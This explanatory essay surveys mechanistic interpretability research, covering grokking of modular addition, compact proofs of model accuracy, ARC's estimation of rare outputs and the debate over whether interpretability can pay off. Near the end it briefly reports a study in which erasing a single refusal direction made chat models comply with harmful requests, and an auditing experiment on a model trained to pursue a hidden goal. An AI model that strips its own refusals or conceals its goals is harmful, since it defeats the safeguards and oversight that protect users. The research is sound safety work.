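| Theory | Length | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 30's table | 8 bits | Nearly n² operations for the center cell at step n, by the best known methods |
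| A stored copy of the first billion center cells | 1 billion bits | One lookup |
| The digit test for rule 90 | A few lines | About log n comparisons |
| A language model with 100 billion parameters | 1.6 trillion bits, at 16 bits each | One forward pass per token |

Computational irreducibility limits how quickly a theory can predict a system's behavior, but it does not by itself limit how short the theory can be. The cellular automaton rule 30 may have no shortcut, yet eight bits are enough to specify its rule. The limit on length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the behavior. It is high for a record of coin tosses, even though anyone can look up a toss at once. A language model's behavior could therefore have a short theory even if it is irreducible, and it could lack one even if it is easy to compute.

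The training program, the data and the random seed together determine a model's parameters, so they are a theory of the model. But the data usually takes more storage than the model, and deriving the parameters would mean repeating the training. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for a more useful theory. They study a trained network's parameters and try to describe the algorithm it carries out in terms a person can follow.

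### A network that learned addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues compressed the behavior of a one-layer transformer into a simple theory. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 50 sum to 150, so the answer is 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. By the end of training, it was also right on nearly all the others.

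The network has about 227,000 parameters, but its method is simple. Imagine a clock face with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, turn the hand by 100 marks and then by 50 more, and it stops at mark 37. The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w is 360° × k/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
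2. It combines them with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it uses these two values to compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, three possible answers to 100 + 50 get these scores:

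| Frequency | Answer 37 (correct) | Answer 38 | Answer 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 would score almost as high as the right one, but with five frequencies the right answer scores well above the others.

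Several tests support this account. The researchers split the network's table of input values into waves and found only six frequencies of any strength, and the rest of the network used five of them. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (113 for each pair). In the most convincing tests, the researchers changed the network's calculations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. The account is incomplete because it describes only 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer well.

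The theory also explained a sudden change in training. The network soon memorized its training pairs but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the algorithm had been developing since about pass 1,400. But they knew which frequencies to track only because they had studied the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will happen.

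An even shorter theory, that the network adds modulo 113, is enough to predict its answers. The researchers knew this from the start because they had chosen the task, whereas nobody starts with a one-line theory of a language model. The researchers learned from the longer theory which parts of the network matter and how it would fail without them.

A theory of one network does not automatically apply to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that other networks learned modular addition by a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and that a network can use several methods at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general algorithm that such networks share.

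### Proofs shorter than a full test

An explanation of a network can sound convincing and still be wrong for some inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) checks explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Running every possible input proves the accuracy exactly but takes the most computation. A shorter proof has to rely on knowledge of how the network works.

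Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would. With the numbers 40, 10, 38 and 5, about 92% of the attention goes to 40.

The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof. These four show the trade-off, averaged over all the networks:

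| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every set of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the way attention averages the numbers. For example, the network must be right on the input 40, 10, 38, 5 if it is right on every input in two simpler sets. Inputs in both sets have 40 as their largest number and 5 in last place, but one set uses only the numbers 40, 5 and 10, and the other only 40, 5 and 38. The proof therefore never has to run inputs with four different numbers. But if the network fails on one of the simpler inputs, the proof has to count 40, 10, 38, 5 as a failure too, even though the network may get it right. This lowers the accuracy the proof can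 guarantee by less than 5 percentage points and makes the proof about four million times shorter.

The shorter proofs lose much more because they estimate parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts contribute to the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one. On half the inputs they contribute 5 and −4, and on the other half −4 and 5. The margin is always 1, so the network is always right. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately adds −4 and −4 to get a margin of −8, so it can't show that the network is right. One of the paper's methods moves the predictable portion of one part's contribution into the other before taking the worst case, which in this example recovers the true margin of 1.

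Gross and colleagues name compounding errors as the main obstacle to short proofs of a model's accuracy. In their networks, the product of four tables of numbers determines most of the attention. This product is very close to a simple pattern in which only the size of each input number matters, so replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. Simplifying each table separately would make the proof even shorter, but the proof would then have to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is far too large to prove anything about accuracy.

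The difference between worst and typical cases grows with the number of errors. If 100 errors of size 1 are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is typically around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about their signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small in a neural network. If they are right, short guarantees about everything a large model does may not exist, even if researchers understand its main mechanisms. They suggest that researchers could settle for arguments about the typical case.

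### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on arguments of this kind. It aims to calculate a network's average behavior from its parameters at least as accurately as one could estimate it by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time.

The benefit would be greatest for rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one case would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

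Multiplying the probabilities of two conditions gives the wrong answer when the conditions aren't independent. Suppose x, y and z are independent fair coin tosses, and a circuit outputs 1 when "x and y" and "y and z" are both true. Each condition has a probability of 1/4, so multiplying gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The actual chance is 1/8, because both conditions depend on y. An accurate method has to keep track of such dependencies.

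*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, when its inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. From the weights, the algorithm calculates the averages of the first layer's values and how those values vary together. It uses these to estimate the same quantities for the next layer, and so on to the output. The simple functions distort the bell curve, so the algorithm can also track further quantities, called higher cumulants, that measure the distortion.

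If a network has n units in each layer, one run takes about n² operations. Estimating its average output to within ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² random inputs, or n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations. They assume a fixed number of layers, very wide layers, a small ε and polynomial functions. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

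The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the advantage over sampling is larger for rare events. With the computation needed to run a million random inputs, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million with an error below 30%. But on real hardware, the algorithms often take longer than sampling because nobody has optimized them for that hardware.

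The main limitation is that these networks are untrained, with random weights. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to supply that information as "advice" gathered during training. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on rare outputs of trained language models, in which methods that use a model's internals did better than plain sampling. The best of those methods still ran the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely. In 2026, ARC started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

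ARC's broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has an explanation, no longer than its parameters, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure, a condition ARC has not defined formally. An early version of the conjecture had a loophole because the explanation could simply state the answer. Definitions of irreducibility have the same problem with stored answers, and ARC solved it in a similar way, by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

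Irreducibility does not refute this conjecture, because the conjecture allows the algorithm to take as long as running the network. But ARC expects the problem to be much harder for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and can carry out any computation. ARC hopes the explanations will lead to better predictions, but it doesn't expect people to understand them, since they could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself.

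### How much of a language model researchers can explain

Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a model's behavior a theory explains, and the available figures measure different things. Many come from replacing part of a model with something easier to read. One such replacement is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active "features", each ideally representing a recognizable concept. When OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature version in 2024, the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

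In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model chooses its next token. They judged that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful cases show only a fraction of what the model does.

The method replaces part of the model with a more readable substitute. In an 18-layer test model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To match the original exactly on a given prompt, the researchers add back the substitute's errors, which they can find only by running the original on that prompt. The result may explain the model's behavior on that prompt, but it isn't a theory that predicts behavior on others.

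So far, researchers can almost fully understand only tiny networks. ARC has published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for researchers to study. The largest one that ARC's own researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

Paul Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems by testing it, but nobody can work out that rate from the way the model operates. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, that the field must solve many problems before it can deliver most of its hoped-for benefits.

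### The dispute over interpretability

In the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might have to fit into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They doubt that so much compression is possible, and add that any explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

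A theory that predicts a model's complete behavior would surely have to be long. If a model knows the birthdays of a million people, the theory needs about a megabyte for the birthdays alone, at about 8.5 bits each. The short proofs about finding the largest number also support the point about unusual cases, since they could not guarantee the right answer on many inputs that the networks handled correctly.

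They also suggest, less convincingly, that if a paragraph could capture a model's behavior, the model could be far smaller and more efficient. This is true of the modular addition network, which a line of code could replace. But a very short theory also describes a stored table of rule 30's first billion center cells, and looking up a cell in the table is much faster than computing it from the theory. A network could likewise be large because its size makes it fast.

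Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in interpretability. In 2021 researchers reported that a unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but when they tried another set of texts, it responded to a different kind. A 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, took months to find units involved in one task, and those units explained less when the question format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

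A related objection holds that an advanced AI system and its surroundings are as irreducible as an ecosystem, so studying the system's internals would provide no shortcut to predicting what it will do. Supporters of this view cite as a warning the Human Brain Project, a large European effort whose founder wanted to simulate a whole brain from its neurons up. They accept that coarse theories can make reliable predictions, but only about a few things.

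This objection assumes that AI systems are irreducible, which nobody has proved. The brain project is also a poor comparison, because neuroscientists lack most of the data about a brain's connections, whereas AI researchers have every parameter of the models they study. Studying the parts of a system can also lead to a coarse theory of the whole. Israeli and Goldenfeld, for example, found the simple description of rule 146's blocks by working from the table for its individual cells.

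Supporters of interpretability can reply that they don't need a theory of everything a model does. To decide whether a purchasing agent is safe, a company might need to know only whether the agent is trying to deceive its users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. An MRI of the brain is useful to doctors even though it doesn't reproduce the patient's thoughts.

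In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, refusals of harmful requests depended on a single direction in the model's activations, which takes only a few thousand numbers to write down. Erasing that direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is a short theory of one important property, although it doesn't predict every request a model will refuse.

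In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to their success.

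Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept some of this evidence. They favor a "top-down" approach that looks for patterns across many units at once, as Arditi and colleagues did. They reject the hope of building a complete account from individual units and their connections. The disagreement is therefore largely about where to start and how much a theory must cover.

Interpretability's supporters would have a much stronger case if researchers used a model's parameters to predict a rare failure that ordinary tests had missed, and later observed it at about the predicted rate. Their method would also have to outperform simple probes and behavioral tests that used the same amount of computation. It would also help if theories of a fixed length kept explaining about the same share of behavior as models grew.

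The critics' case would be stronger if useful theories grew longer in proportion to the size of the models, or kept failing on new kinds of input. To support the argument from irreducibility, critics would need to show that predicting even specific properties, such as whether a model is being deceptive, takes about as much computation as running the model in every relevant situation.

ARC's work may soon provide some of this evidence. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computation has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
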